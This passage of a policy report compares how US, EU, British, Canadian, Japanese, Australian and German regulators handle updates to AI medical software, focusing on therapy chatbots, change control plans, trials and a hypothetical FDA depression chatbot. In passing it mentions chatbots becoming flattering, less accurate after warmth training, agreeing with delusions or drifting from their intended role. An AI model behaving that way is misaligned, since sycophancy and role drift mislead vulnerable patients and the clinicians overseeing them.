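The best argument for the FDA's narrow scope is that the agency authorises these changes before anyone knows how they will turn out. That is responsible only if the tests can catch a bad result, and nobody can design such tests for a change the plan barely describes. The agency does accept that more comprehensive testing could support a broader set of changes. The case for making it simpler to add a first plan is stronger than the case for broadening the scope, because it would change the paperwork without weakening the tests.

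Some companies would prefer to avoid the 510(k) process altogether. According to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, the FDA recently rejected a petition to exempt programs that help detect abnormalities on scans, and reaffirmed change control plans as its preferred way to manage updates to these devices.

#### The public sees too little

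Dabek and colleagues checked the information on each plan for four things: a list of changes, a protocol for making them, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment. They found all four for 72% of the plans. Notification was missing for about a quarter. Where the maker described how it would notify users, the most common method was changing the labelling or instructions (70%). Only 33% planned a notice in the device's own interface and 30% planned to contact users directly, though many planned more than one method. A busy clinician could easily miss a change that appears only in a revised manual.

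A plan may have been complete even if the public information about it is not, because the FDA sees details that the public doesn't. Makers have a fair reason to keep some details secret, since competitors could learn from a full plan what the maker intends to build. But that is a weak reason to withhold the acceptance criteria. A hospital could use a criterion such as "sensitivity will not fall below 85%" to judge the device, and a competitor would learn little from it.

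#### Nobody knows how well updated devices perform

Published reviews count plans but not the updates that makers have released under them, so they can't show whether the updated devices became more accurate or how often a change failed its tests. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* also reports that it is hard to see whether the scheme is delivering the faster updates companies hoped for.

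The FDA may not see the results of each update promptly, because the maker keeps the evidence in its own files. If the maker later applies for a change outside the plan, it should summarise the updates it has already made, but the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether those were adequate. Reports of harm may not reveal a problem either. *AEGIS* points out that a gradual decline in performance isn't a reportable event, so the FDA's database of such reports can't capture it.

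With a plan, the maker still has to produce and keep the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA. If it released a bad update, there would be a record of its tests, or the lack of one would be suspicious. The maker should also have a plan for monitoring safety and performance after each update. These duties give companies a reason to be careful, but doctors and patients don't learn from them whether the updates worked. Makers could publish each update's test results next to the original acceptance criteria, as the published work on Fibresolve partly does, while revealing very little about how to build the device.

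## How do regulators outside the United States handle software changes?

A company that sells an authorised therapy chatbot in several countries may need a different permission in each country for the same update. In the US, it can ask the FDA to authorise a change control plan along with the device. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia also separate important changes from routine ones, but they differ in who decides which changes are important and in whether a maker can get planned changes approved in advance.

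### The EU's device rules

The EU leaves the assessment of most medical devices to notified bodies, independent organisations that member states designate. A chatbot in class IIa or above needs a certificate from one of them. The maker then generally needs that body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023) calls this approach inflexible for software, and asks how the maker of a model that trains continuously could be certain that a change isn't "substantial" or "significant".

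The most detailed official examples of significant and minor software changes are in guidance by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national regulators. Under this guidance, a changed algorithm is significant, and a bug fix or a new look for the user interface is minor (MDCG, 2020). The guidance is for legacy devices, which have certificates under older EU law and can stay on sale for a few more years if their makers don't significantly change the design or intended purpose. It doesn't cover how notified bodies should assess changes to newer devices, but the examples are a useful hint.

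Giving a chatbot a warmer persona could count as a change to its presentation or to its algorithm. Patients would see only a change in presentation, but if the company retrained the model to make it warmer, a notified body could reasonably call the model the algorithm. If the company got the same warmth by editing the system prompt, the model would stay the same, even though patients might not be able to tell the two versions apart.

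The EU may soon loosen its rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would require notified bodies to sort changes into three groups: those a manufacturer can make without telling them, those it must report but can make without approval, and those that need approval. Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer would also agree on a predetermined change control plan. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* that the manufacturer could then make the specified changes without prior notification.

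The proposal would also move some software into lower risk classes. If a therapy chatbot ended up in class I, no notified body would normally review its updates.

The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos*, 2026). Parliament and the member states then have to agree on a final version. Even after that, makers may have to wait, because notified bodies would first need to update their procedures and contracts (Baker McKenzie, *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic*, 2025).

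### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has its own rule for high-risk AI systems, which need a new conformity assessment (the formal check that they meet the law's requirements) after a "substantial modification". A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which includes every device in class IIa or above, according to guidance in MDCG (2025).

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains the definition. A change made after a system goes on sale is a substantial modification if the maker didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it does at least one of two things:

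- it affects the system's compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness, risk management and human oversight
- it modifies the intended purpose for which the system went through its assessment

The Act explicitly provides for systems that continue to learn after release. A change isn't a substantial modification if the maker specified it in advance, included it in the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. Performance still has to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

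Suppose a company has a certificate for a chatbot that treats adults with depression, and retrains it to sound warmer. The intended purpose stays the same, but the chatbot could become less accurate, as models trained for warmth did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. If the company hadn't planned for that loss of accuracy, the update would probably be a substantial modification. It probably wouldn't be if the initial assessment had included retraining for warmth with a limit on errors, and the new version stayed within that limit.

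If the new version is just as accurate but patients badly miss the old one, their distress could be relevant because the Act requires makers to manage risks to health. But the definition doesn't specify how much distress would affect compliance, or whether grief over a lost persona counts as a health risk.

The definition draws on the EU's *Blue Guide*, a general guide to product rules. As a rule of thumb, a change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk beyond the original assessment. The maker doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect. This is sensible for a machine with separate parts, but training a language model to be warmer may also change how it handles suicidal messages, and the company would have to repeat the tests to find out.

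#### What the Commission has yet to settle

The Commission has to publish guidelines on substantial modification, but hadn't done so when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines list the parts of a system where a change can occur: the model (including fine-tuning and training on new human feedback), the system prompt and connected tools, the safety filters, and the arrangements for human oversight. Schnurr's example of a prompt change is a revision that "unlocks new capabilities". An instruction to be more deferential adds no new capability, but it might make a chatbot more likely to agree with a delusion. If the Commission used only Schnurr's example, the guidelines could fail to cover many persona changes.

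It is also unclear how the rules apply when a maker replaces the underlying foundation model. Schnurr's answer depends largely on whether the initial assessment anticipated the replacement. Makers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly at the start, while a careful notified body would want descriptions specific enough to test.

An update to one product can make another less safe, and this effect may not count as a modification of either. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one program to score patients' risk before surgery and another to raise alarms based on those scores. The scoring program's maker updates it under a plan agreed in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program then performs worse because its maker tested it with the old scores. A therapy chatbot that relied on a separate suicide-screening tool could become less safe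 in the same way, without any change to the chatbot.

The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that it's unclear how this applies to A/B tests, like the one OpenAI ran before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. For medical devices, MDCG counts a clinical investigation as real-world testing and permits it if the maker follows device law. A company that gave a retrained therapy chatbot to a tenth of its patients might therefore have to treat the rollout as a clinical investigation.

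### How the two EU laws fit together

The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group describes substantial modification as a concept specific to the AI Act, and says regulators will have to assess how it applies to medical devices once the Commission publishes its guidelines. Until then, an update could in principle need a new assessment under the AI Act or medical device law, but not both.

For high-risk devices that continue to learn, the same document concludes that a change specified in advance and assessed under the AI Act also shouldn't count as a change to the certified device under the Medical Device Regulation. Makers could therefore satisfy both laws with one plan. However, the document isn't legally binding and doesn't represent the Commission's official position.

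It's also unclear whether most chatbots would qualify. Companies usually retrain a model separately and then release a fixed version, so the chatbot doesn't keep learning in use. The AI Act's general definition leaves out any planned change, so planned retraining would probably be safe under that law. But MDCG's conclusion about the Medical Device Regulation covers only devices that continue to learn. A maker could argue that a chatbot retrained every month meets that description, but it would be wise to get its notified body to agree first. MDCG expects later EU guidance on change control plans to build on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of regulators from several countries.

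### The EU timetable

Device makers don't yet have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and these rules were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*) and moved that date to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

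The MDCG document predates the amendment and still gives the 2027 date. By its reasoning, a device already on sale comes under the high-risk rules if its maker significantly changes the design on or after the start date. A company could therefore delay complying by avoiding significant design changes, an unfortunate incentive if its chatbot needs a safety fix.

Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) notes that the European Commission's December 2025 proposal would make device law the main framework for AI in medical devices. If the proposal becomes law before the August 2028 start date, the substantial modification test may never apply to therapy chatbots in its present form.

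### Britain

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and still regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Approved bodies do the work that notified bodies do in the EU. NHS guidance lists removing bugs as an example of a minor change. Its examples of significant changes are a change in use and automating a decision that previously needed a user's input. A therapy chatbot would fit the latter if it stopped asking a clinician before closing crisis alerts, but a change in its tone isn't among the examples.

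Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, supports change control plans, but the 2002 device regulations don't formally provide for them, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*. A British maker with a plan therefore lacks the clear legal protection that a US maker gets. The NHS expects upcoming changes to the regulations to introduce the plans.

Great Britain has already tightened its monitoring rules. Since 16 June 2025, makers selling devices there have had to keep a surveillance plan for each device, collect data on how it performs in use and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious public health threats. The general limit used to be 30 days. These duties apply however a harmful change came about, so a maker can't avoid them by classing a new persona as a minor change. But an update that made many patients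 slightly worse might not produce any single incident serious enough to report.

#### The AI Airlock

The MHRA launched the AI Airlock in 2024 to work with companies on unresolved regulatory problems, using real products and simulated scenarios. The pilot identified three problems for a second phase, which drew 51 applications, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*. Two of these problems apply directly to chatbots: how to define and enforce the intended purpose of a system whose functions and clinical influence can change, and how to manage repeated updates safely. The third was how to test AI used in laboratory diagnostics.

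Intended purpose is particularly hard to enforce for a chatbot that can discuss anything. Suppose a company gets approval for a chatbot that coaches people through exercises for insomnia, and a later version starts helping them with panic attacks and marital problems. The company's description of the product could still be true but incomplete, while patients come to use it as a general therapist.

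The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes applying a change control plan to a tool based on a large language model, to explore how regulation could allow more frequent updates. The NHS sees value in such plans but says that how to design them to allow meaningful changes without compromising safety remains a significant question. One of the MHRA's main conclusions from the second phase of the AI Airlock is that AI devices benefit from regulation across their whole life. That supports checking a chatbot after each update, but it doesn't specify how much the replies may change.

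Further proposals may come from the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025 and asked to recommend a new framework in 2026.

### Joint principles, Canada, Japan and Australia

The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published five guiding principles for change control plans in October 2023. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed with the device's whole life in mind. A focused and bounded plan describes specific changes within the device's original intended use, and how to stop or reverse any that fail. A plan to retrain a chatbot to refer more suicidal users to a crisis line, with a limit on needless referrals, might qualify, but a plan to make it more empathetic would be too vague. The principles are influential, but Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating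 software and AI* stresses that they aren't law.

Canada has gone further than Britain in putting change control plans into practice. Health Canada's 2025 guidance on machine learning devices lets a maker include a plan in its licence application. Once Health Canada has authorised the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without applying to amend the licence each time. Without a plan, the maker of a higher-risk device needs an amendment before any significant change, one that could reasonably be expected to affect safety or effectiveness. The Canadian regulations explicitly mention changes to software, so retraining a model could count as a significant change, but they don't mention how software talks to people.

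Japan wrote advance approval into law in 2020, two years before the US did. Under a scheme called IDATEN, the maker submits a plan of future changes, and the health ministry confirms it after a review by the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency. The maker then notifies the regulator before making each change, instead of applying for a new approval. The ministry can order the maker to stop if the change doesn't match the plan. The US scheme lacks this useful safeguard, since a US maker mostly keeps the evidence for each update in its own files. For a chatbot, the notification would be most useful if it included test results from long conversations as well as a description of the new model.

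Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, reviewed its rules for medical software and AI and reported in July 2025 that the existing framework was largely suitable but needed clearer definitions and guidance. The review didn't create a change plan scheme like Japan's. Australia also often relies on assessments by overseas regulators and notified bodies, so those bodies may in practice make the decision about an update. The bigger gap for mental health is that Australian law excludes some digital mental health tools from device regulation if they follow established clinical guidelines and show users which ones. This exclusion makes sense for a fixed course of exercises but is much harder to justify for a generative chatbot, which may follow the guidelines in one version and depart from them in the next.

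### Who approves a change, and does manner count?

| Place | Who approves an important change | Legal status of a plan agreed in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | FDA | Binding under a 2022 law if the maker uses it |
| EU | Notified body | The AI Act will recognise planned changes from August 2028; the device regulation has no explicit scheme yet |
| Great Britain | Approved body | No formal status yet |
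| Canada | Health Canada | Authorised with the device licence, under official guidance |
| Japan | Health ministry | Set out in law; the maker must notify each change |
| Australia | National regulator, often relying on overseas assessments | No dedicated scheme |

None of these systems has a specific rule on conversational manner. Regulators assess whether a change could affect safety, performance or intended use, so a new manner is significant if it could do so. A change in the chatbot's claimed role is probably the easiest to classify. If an update made a sleep coach introduce itself as a therapist for depression, a regulator could treat that as a new intended use without measuring the chatbot's warmth.

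Most persona changes are subtler, and the maker is usually the first to judge whether they matter. A company that considers tone cosmetic may never run the tests that would show otherwise. Standard tests of knowledge and refusals might also miss the problem, since they largely missed the effects of warmth training.

The rules also depend on the maker knowing about the change. If a supplier alters the foundation model behind a therapy chatbot without announcing it, the chatbot's maker is still responsible for the device but can't seek approval for an update it doesn't know about. A notified body could reduce this risk by making version pinning a condition of the certificate, though none of the rules described here explicitly requires it.

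## What do authorised digital therapeutics show about changing software?

The mental health treatments that the FDA has authorised consist of lessons and exercises that people wrote in advance, so the version a patient uses is close to the version in the trial. No mental health product authorised so far depends on a supplier's language model. The authorised treatments are still the nearest precedents for a therapy chatbot, because they show what evidence the FDA wants from software that treats a mental disorder and what their makers had to do to change that software.

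### Lessons written in advance

The first was reSET, an app from the US company Pear Therapeutics for people with substance use disorder. The FDA authorised it in 2017 as a new type of device. The FDA's summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, describes 62 lessons, including a user guide and 31 core lessons that patients complete in a fixed order. After most lessons, patients take a short quiz, and the app repeats any question they get wrong until they have answered it correctly three times. Patients who pass get to spin a virtual wheel, and clinics can turn the winnings into small prizes.

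Later products follow much the same pattern:

| Product | Condition | Authorised | Course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reSET | Substance use disorder | 2017 | 62 lessons over 12 weeks |
| Somryst | Chronic insomnia | March 2020 | Nine weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy |
| Rejoyn | Major depression, alongside medication | March 2024 | 18 memory exercises and 18 short lessons over six weeks |
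| MamaLift Plus | Mild to moderate postpartum depression | 2024 | Eight-week programme |
| DaylightRx | Generalised anxiety disorder | 2024 | Lessons on techniques for reducing worry |
| Motivista | Negative symptoms of schizophrenia | July 2026 | 44 lessons and 17 goals over 16 weeks |

Some authorised digital therapeutics adapt to the patient. The maker's summary of Motivista, attached to the clearance letter from the FDA (2026), mentions adaptive goals, personalised messages and a "Digital Working Alliance", presumably meant to recreate some of the bond between patient and therapist. But the summary doesn't describe the app generating any text.

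All six products fall under one regulation, 21 CFR 882.5801, which the FDA created for reSET. It covers prescription software that provides behavioural therapy alongside treatment by a clinician. It also imposes special controls, conditions that every device of this type must meet. The text, in FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders* (2025), has three main requirements:

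- Clinical data must describe a validated model of behavioural therapy for the disorder, and validate that model "as implemented by the device".
- The maker must describe the software in detail, test it, analyse its hazards and show that it effectively implements the therapy.
- The labelling must warn that the device is not a standalone therapy or a substitute for medication. It must also include illustrated instructions, a list of compatible devices and, for doctors, a summary of the clinical testing.

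The words "as implemented by the device" matter most for updates, because they require evidence from the product itself. A chatbot's maker couldn't rely on decades of research on cognitive behavioural therapy. But the regulation doesn't specify how much the product can change before the evidence no longer applies, so the limit depends on the FDA's general rules on significant changes.

The special controls also assume that the maker knows what the device will tell patients. *FDA Perspective* (Scott, 2025), a presentation by FDA official Pamela Scott to the agency's advisers, lists the risks these controls address as ineffective treatment, software failure that delays access, and misuse. It doesn't list dangerous advice, which is reasonable when an editor has read the lessons. For generative products, it adds missed crises, physical illness mistaken for a mental disorder, and wrong therapeutic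 content. It gives examples of safeguards, such as an escalation plan, only for crises. For the other two risks, the safeguards column contains only a question mark.

### How their makers changed them

Pear sold reSET as a phone app, but the trial had tested a desktop version. The trial assigned 507 people in outpatient treatment to either usual care or reSET with less face-to-face therapy. In the last four weeks, 29.7% of the reSET group were abstinent, compared with 16.0% of the usual-care group. The FDA accepted the app without a second trial because a side-by-side comparison showed that its content and format were equivalent to the desktop version's.

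This was a sensible shortcut for written lessons, since a reviewer can read both versions in full, but a chatbot has no complete text to compare. Even with written lessons, the FDA worried that most participants had mainly used the desktop version at their clinic, where staff might have noticed if they were unwell. A separate analysis of people who used it elsewhere still found a benefit.

Pear needed a new clearance to treat a different group of patients. It applied on 1 December 2017 for reSET-O, a version for people taking medication for opioid addiction, and FDA (2018) cleared it just over a year later. The original reSET trial suggests this caution was justified. Among the 108 participants who mainly used opioids, 5.7% were abstinent with reSET, against 15.9% with usual care. The subgroup was small, but the result shows that lessons that help one group may not help another.

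An app with fixed content can still change in unwanted ways. Patients using reSET were supposed to earn a spin of the reward wheel when a drug test came back negative. From August 2020 to the end of April 2021, a software fault gave them the spin even when they tested positive, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall reSET Mobile App* (2021). Pear released a fix on 30 April and emailed customers about three weeks later, advising clinicians to review the affected patients. The start date suggests that an update introduced the fault, though the recall notice doesn't confirm this.

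Pear broke a simple rule that an automated test could have checked in seconds, yet the fault lasted nearly nine months. It would be much harder to spot that a chatbot had become slightly more willing to agree with hopeless thoughts. But once Pear found the fault, device law clearly required it to tell clinicians what had gone wrong and when, whereas a wellness app's users might never have heard about such a fault.

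The FDA has also run a pilot that judged companies instead of individual products. The idea was to let companies with a good record of building and monitoring software release products and updates with less review. Medtech Insight's *FDA OK’s Insomnia Treatment Through Software Pre-Cert Program* reports that Somryst was the first product cleared through the pilot. In 2022 the agency concluded that it couldn't put the idea into practice under existing law.

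None of this is a precedent for approving changes to therapy in advance. The FDA (2024) lists Rejoyn as having no predetermined change control plan, and Motivista's clearance letter doesn't mention one. Their makers may have seen little need for one because the lessons rarely change.

### Germany's prescribable apps

In Germany, doctors have been able to prescribe health apps from an official directory since 2020, and public health insurers pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps to list. A maker must show that its app benefits patients, but it can get a provisional listing while it collects the evidence. Many of the apps are for mental health. One of them, deprexis, treats depression through a kind of conversation in which the user picks from prewritten replies.

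German law requires the maker of a listed app to notify BfArM promptly of any significant change. BfArM then has three months to decide whether to amend the listing or remove the app. Roughly speaking, a change is significant if it affects the basis for the listing, including safety, data protection and the evidence of benefit. The maker must keep records of its changes, and BfArM can demand them if it learns that the maker failed to report one.

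The link to benefit is useful for chatbots because an update that made a chatbot colder could weaken the evidence insurers rely on when they pay for it, even if the update didn't make it unsafe. But the three-month decision period would suit chatbots poorly, because a company that retrained its model every month could have three changes waiting for a decision at once.

Patients had used the scheme more than 800,000 times by the end of 2024, according to the national association of public health insurers. This figure measures demand for the apps, not how many changes their makers reported or whether BfArM stopped any harmful ones.

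### Does a trial still count after the model changes?

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built by fine-tuning open models on dialogues written by experts. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to receive access to Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

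After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting group, on a scale of 0 to 27. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot, and the differences remained at eight weeks. Staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over participants' safety and 13 times to correct Therabot's replies, for example when it gave medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under close human supervision, which few commercial products have.

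Woebot Health later published a two-week trial more directly relevant to updates, in which 160 adults received either a generative or a scripted version of its chatbot. Users rated the two about equally, and neither caused a serious adverse event. This is mildly reassuring about replacing a script with a model, but two weeks is too short to show whether the treatment works as well.

How far Therabot's result would carry over to a new model depends on why people got better. If they benefited mainly from regular attention and a prompt to reflect, almost any competent chatbot might do as well. If they benefited from the particular way researchers trained Therabot to respond, switching to a new foundation model could lose the effect. Comparing Therabot users with people on a waiting list can't separate these explanations, because those on the list received neither regular attention nor Therabot's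 responses.

Comparing an app with a sham version helps separate the effect of its therapy from other causes of improvement. In Rejoyn's trial, 386 people with depression who were taking antidepressants used either Rejoyn or a sham, a similar-looking app with a memory game and no therapy. According to a summary written by Rejoyn's maker, the drug company Otsuka, and published by the FDA, depression scores fell by 8.78 points with Rejoyn and 6.66 with the sham, so people improved about three-quarters as much without the therapy. The difference of 2.12 points was statistically significant among everyone assigned to a group. In the slightly smaller group that the researchers had chosen for the main analysis, the difference was 1.78 points and narrowly missed significance. Otsuka pointed to consistent results on other measures, and the FDA cleared Rejoyn.

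An effect this small would be easy to lose in an update and very hard to miss it by, statistically speaking, without a huge trial. Suppose an update halved Rejoyn's advantage, a loss of 1.06 points. The trial's results imply that patients' scores vary with a standard deviation of about 9 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss, the number of patients needed on each version is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 9² ÷ 1.06² ≈ 1,130

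That is nearly six times as many people per group as in the original trial, all followed for six weeks, and no company could do this for every update.

Trials of this size provide even less evidence about rare harms. If none of Therabot's 106 users had suffered a particular harm, its true rate could still have been as high as about 2.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An original trial therefore provides some evidence that a new model will benefit users, provided the therapy stays much the same, but almost no evidence that it will be safe in a crisis, so the maker has to test crisis safety again.

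Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes several options between a few automated tests and a full trial that the FDA is considering for generative devices. A maker could run the new version on past patients' messages, or have it draft unsent replies while the old version handles the real conversation. It could also have actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge how the new version handles real cases. Actors seem particularly useful for testing a therapy chatbot, because they can react to what the new version writes. Such tests could show whether it still delivers the therapy, but not whether depressed people get better.

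### UpDoc: a conversation around fixed rules

Developers can also protect the evidence by separating the language model from the part of the software that treats the patient. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets the insulin plan, including doses, blood sugar targets and rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or chat, and the app replies with the next instruction.

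The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* confirms that one part of UpDoc, the "Conversation Service", talks to the patient, while the app separately calculates insulin instructions from the clinician's settings. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention, according to the company's summary in FDA (2025). The FDA cleared UpDoc without new clinical testing, relying on software, security and usability tests.

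Neither document mentions a language model. The claim that UpDoc uses one comes from the company, which describes it as the first medical device of its kind to use language models that talk to patients, as the law firm McGuireWoods reports. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that the public record doesn't identify any model, version or prompt, and that the company's announcement might even refer to a different clearance. A government spokesperson also told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised no generative AI device, which is hard to reconcile with the company's claim. Perhaps the agency doesn't count a model that only collects data, or perhaps the cleared version didn't include a language model. UpDoc is therefore good evidence that the FDA accepts a conversation around fixed rules, but weaker evidence that it has accepted a language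 model to conduct that conversation.

UpDoc also has a change control plan, which lets the company add newly approved insulins, new languages, new ways to enter data and some dosing features. Every change has to pass all the software tests, and data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. The dosing calculation must stay deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. The plan spares the company new clearances like the one that the maker of a similar insulin app, iSage Rx, needed in 2024 to add a type of combination drug, as the FDA's *510(k) Summary* (2024) and Innolitics (2024) show. But replacing the model behind the conversation isn't among UpDoc's listed changes, and none of the published criteria covers tone.

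#### Could a therapy chatbot work this way?

For some tasks, a chatbot could be paired with a fixed program. The chatbot could ask a patient about sleep, mood and suicidal thoughts in ordinary conversation and turn the answers into scores. The fixed program would use those scores to choose one of 18 written lessons or alert a clinician. A new model might phrase the questions differently, but it couldn't invent a lesson or decide that a suicidal patient didn't need help.

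The model could still misunderstand the patient. If someone writes "I won't be a problem for anyone by Christmas" and the model records no suicidal thoughts, the fixed program will follow its rules correctly and do nothing. Innolitics likewise sees the main risk in UpDoc's design as the model failing to extract the right facts and pass them on. This kind of error is fairly easy to test for, since clinicians can agree on the correct score for most messages and compare both versions of the model against it.

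The greater difficulty is that conversation is a large part of the treatment in psychotherapy, whereas diabetes is treated with insulin. If the model may only ask questions and introduce lessons, the product is close to Rejoyn with a friendlier interface. If it may discuss the patient's marriage for an hour, the fixed rules no longer cover most of what could help or harm the patient. A maker would have to choose how much open conversation to give up for stability, and people who want someone to talk to may prefer an unregulated chatbot without such limits.

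### Pear, Woebot and who pays

Companies that took the regulated route have often struggled to make money. Pear had three authorised products when it filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. Its 2022 revenue of about $12.7 million was far below its costs. Its chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers for refusing to pay for treatments that doctors were willing to prescribe. Buyers paid only about $6 million for its assets, so FDA authorisation alone was evidently worth little.

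Woebot's closure looks more like a regulatory failure. Its chatbot used scripted replies and had reached about 1.5 million people when the company shut the app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the app closed mainly because meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation was costly and difficult. She also said that AI was moving faster than the agency, which had not yet decided how to regulate products based on large language models.

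Some people in the industry conclude that regulation pushes makers towards wellness apps, which need no FDA review if they avoid medical claims. Regulation does add costs. Motivista's maker, Click Therapeutics, screened 1,205 people to find 457 for its trial, then had to follow them for months. A wellness app can launch without a trial and change the next day. Darcy's account suggests that uncertainty can discourage companies as much as cost does, since they can't budget for requirements that nobody has written.

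Pear failed even though it had already met the FDA's requirements. Akili, which made a prescription video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, switched from prescriptions to selling directly to consumers in 2023, after insurers were slow to cover the game. It still sought and won FDA authorisation for the adult version, so it was leaving the insurance system rather than FDA regulation. Germany's scheme guarantees payment, but companies there still depend on the price. The maker of Zanadio, an obesity app, became insolvent in 2023 after arbitrators set a price far below what it had been charging.

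Some companies have moved in the opposite direction. Big Health already offered a digital anxiety programme, Daylight, and used it to develop the prescription version, Drug Topics (2024) reports. When the company won clearance for its insomnia treatment in August 2024, it hoped that new fees from Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, would help it get paid, according to Medtech Insight's *Big Health Gets Good Night Sleep With FDA Approval Of Insomnia Digital Therapeutic*. Since 2025, Medicare has had billing codes for digital mental health treatments, which apply only to FDA-authorised devices. Private insurers such as Premera now list one of these codes too, though a code doesn't guarantee payment.

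Investors are still funding regulated products. The drug company Boehringer Ingelheim invested $50 million in Click in 2026, but it also transferred the rights to sell Motivista to Click, according to pharmaphorum's *Boehringer transfers schizophrenia DTx selling rights to Click*.

Lack of payment seems to have damaged scripted products more than regulation did. For generative chatbots, unclear rules and competition from free assistants probably matter more. Lack of payment and regulation also reinforce each other, because an expensive trial is a reasonable investment only if insurers will pay for the result. Simpler rules for updates would reduce the cost of staying regulated, but they wouldn't bring a company like Pear more paying customers.

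## Could a change control plan cover a new persona or a new model?

The FDA hasn't authorised a generative therapy chatbot, so there is no real change control plan to examine. But in November 2025 the agency described a hypothetical chatbot to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, in enough detail to work out what a plan could cover. The chatbot runs on a large language model and imitates a conversation with a human therapist. Doctors would prescribe it to adults aged 22 and over who have major depression and aren't in therapy. The patient in the FDA's scenario is sometimes tearful, has consistently refused therapy and would use the chatbot alone at home.

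### What the FDA and its advisers said about changes

In its briefing for the meeting, the FDA wrote that change control plans may be particularly useful for algorithms that adapt, including generative AI. It would focus on five things in such a plan:

- how specifically the maker describes each change
- the limits on automatic updates
- how the maker will track the device's performance over time
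- how the labelling will tell users that an automatic change has taken place
- any duty to notify people if the device departs from its intended function

The last of these matters especially for chatbots, because a chatbot can leave its role without appearing to malfunction. A depression chatbot that started giving legal advice about a divorce would still seem to be working normally. However, the briefing isn't guidance, and a maker would still have to propose its own limits.

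The FDA also asked the committee about selling the hypothetical device without a prescription, letting it diagnose depression by itself, using it for several conditions and offering it to people under 22. Each of these changes would affect who uses the chatbot or what they use it for. The FDA didn't ask about retraining the model or giving the chatbot a new persona.

According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee listed data drift among the weaknesses of language models, along with made-up answers and bias. Data drift doesn't cover changes to the model itself. The committee came closer to addressing behavioural drift when it said makers should keep a product's function from shifting away from its intended use. Several members also thought information about the foundation model would be useful on the label. If the maker kept that information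 current, a doctor could at least see that the model had changed.

The committee named unhealthy parasocial relationships as a risk when it discussed versions sold without a prescription. These are one-sided bonds, which can form when people treat a chatbot as a person. Some of the committee's other suggestions would probably discourage them, including automatic reminders of what the device is for, limits on screen time and a clear statement that the AI isn't a human therapist.

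### Four changes to the depression chatbot

Suppose the FDA authorises this chatbot and its maker later wants to make four changes. A change control plan would suit some much better than others.

| Change | Can the maker specify it in advance? | Does the intended use stay the same? | Who would notice a failure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better handling of suicidal messages | Yes | Yes | Clinicians, if they review conversations |
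| Warmer tone | Partly | Yes, on paper | Patients would notice the warmth, but perhaps not the extra flattery |
| Companion persona with long-term memory | Only the memory | Doubtful | Possibly nobody for months |
| New foundation model from the supplier | Only the limits and tests | Only if the new model keeps to its role | The maker, if it can test the model before patients use it |

#### Suicidal messages

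The maker finds that the chatbot misses indirect signs of suicidal intent, such as when a patient mentions finding a new home for the dog and then thanks the chatbot for everything. It wants to retrain the model on conversations like this. The plan could describe the failure, the new training data and the tests quite precisely, and the chatbot would still be treating the same patients for the same condition.

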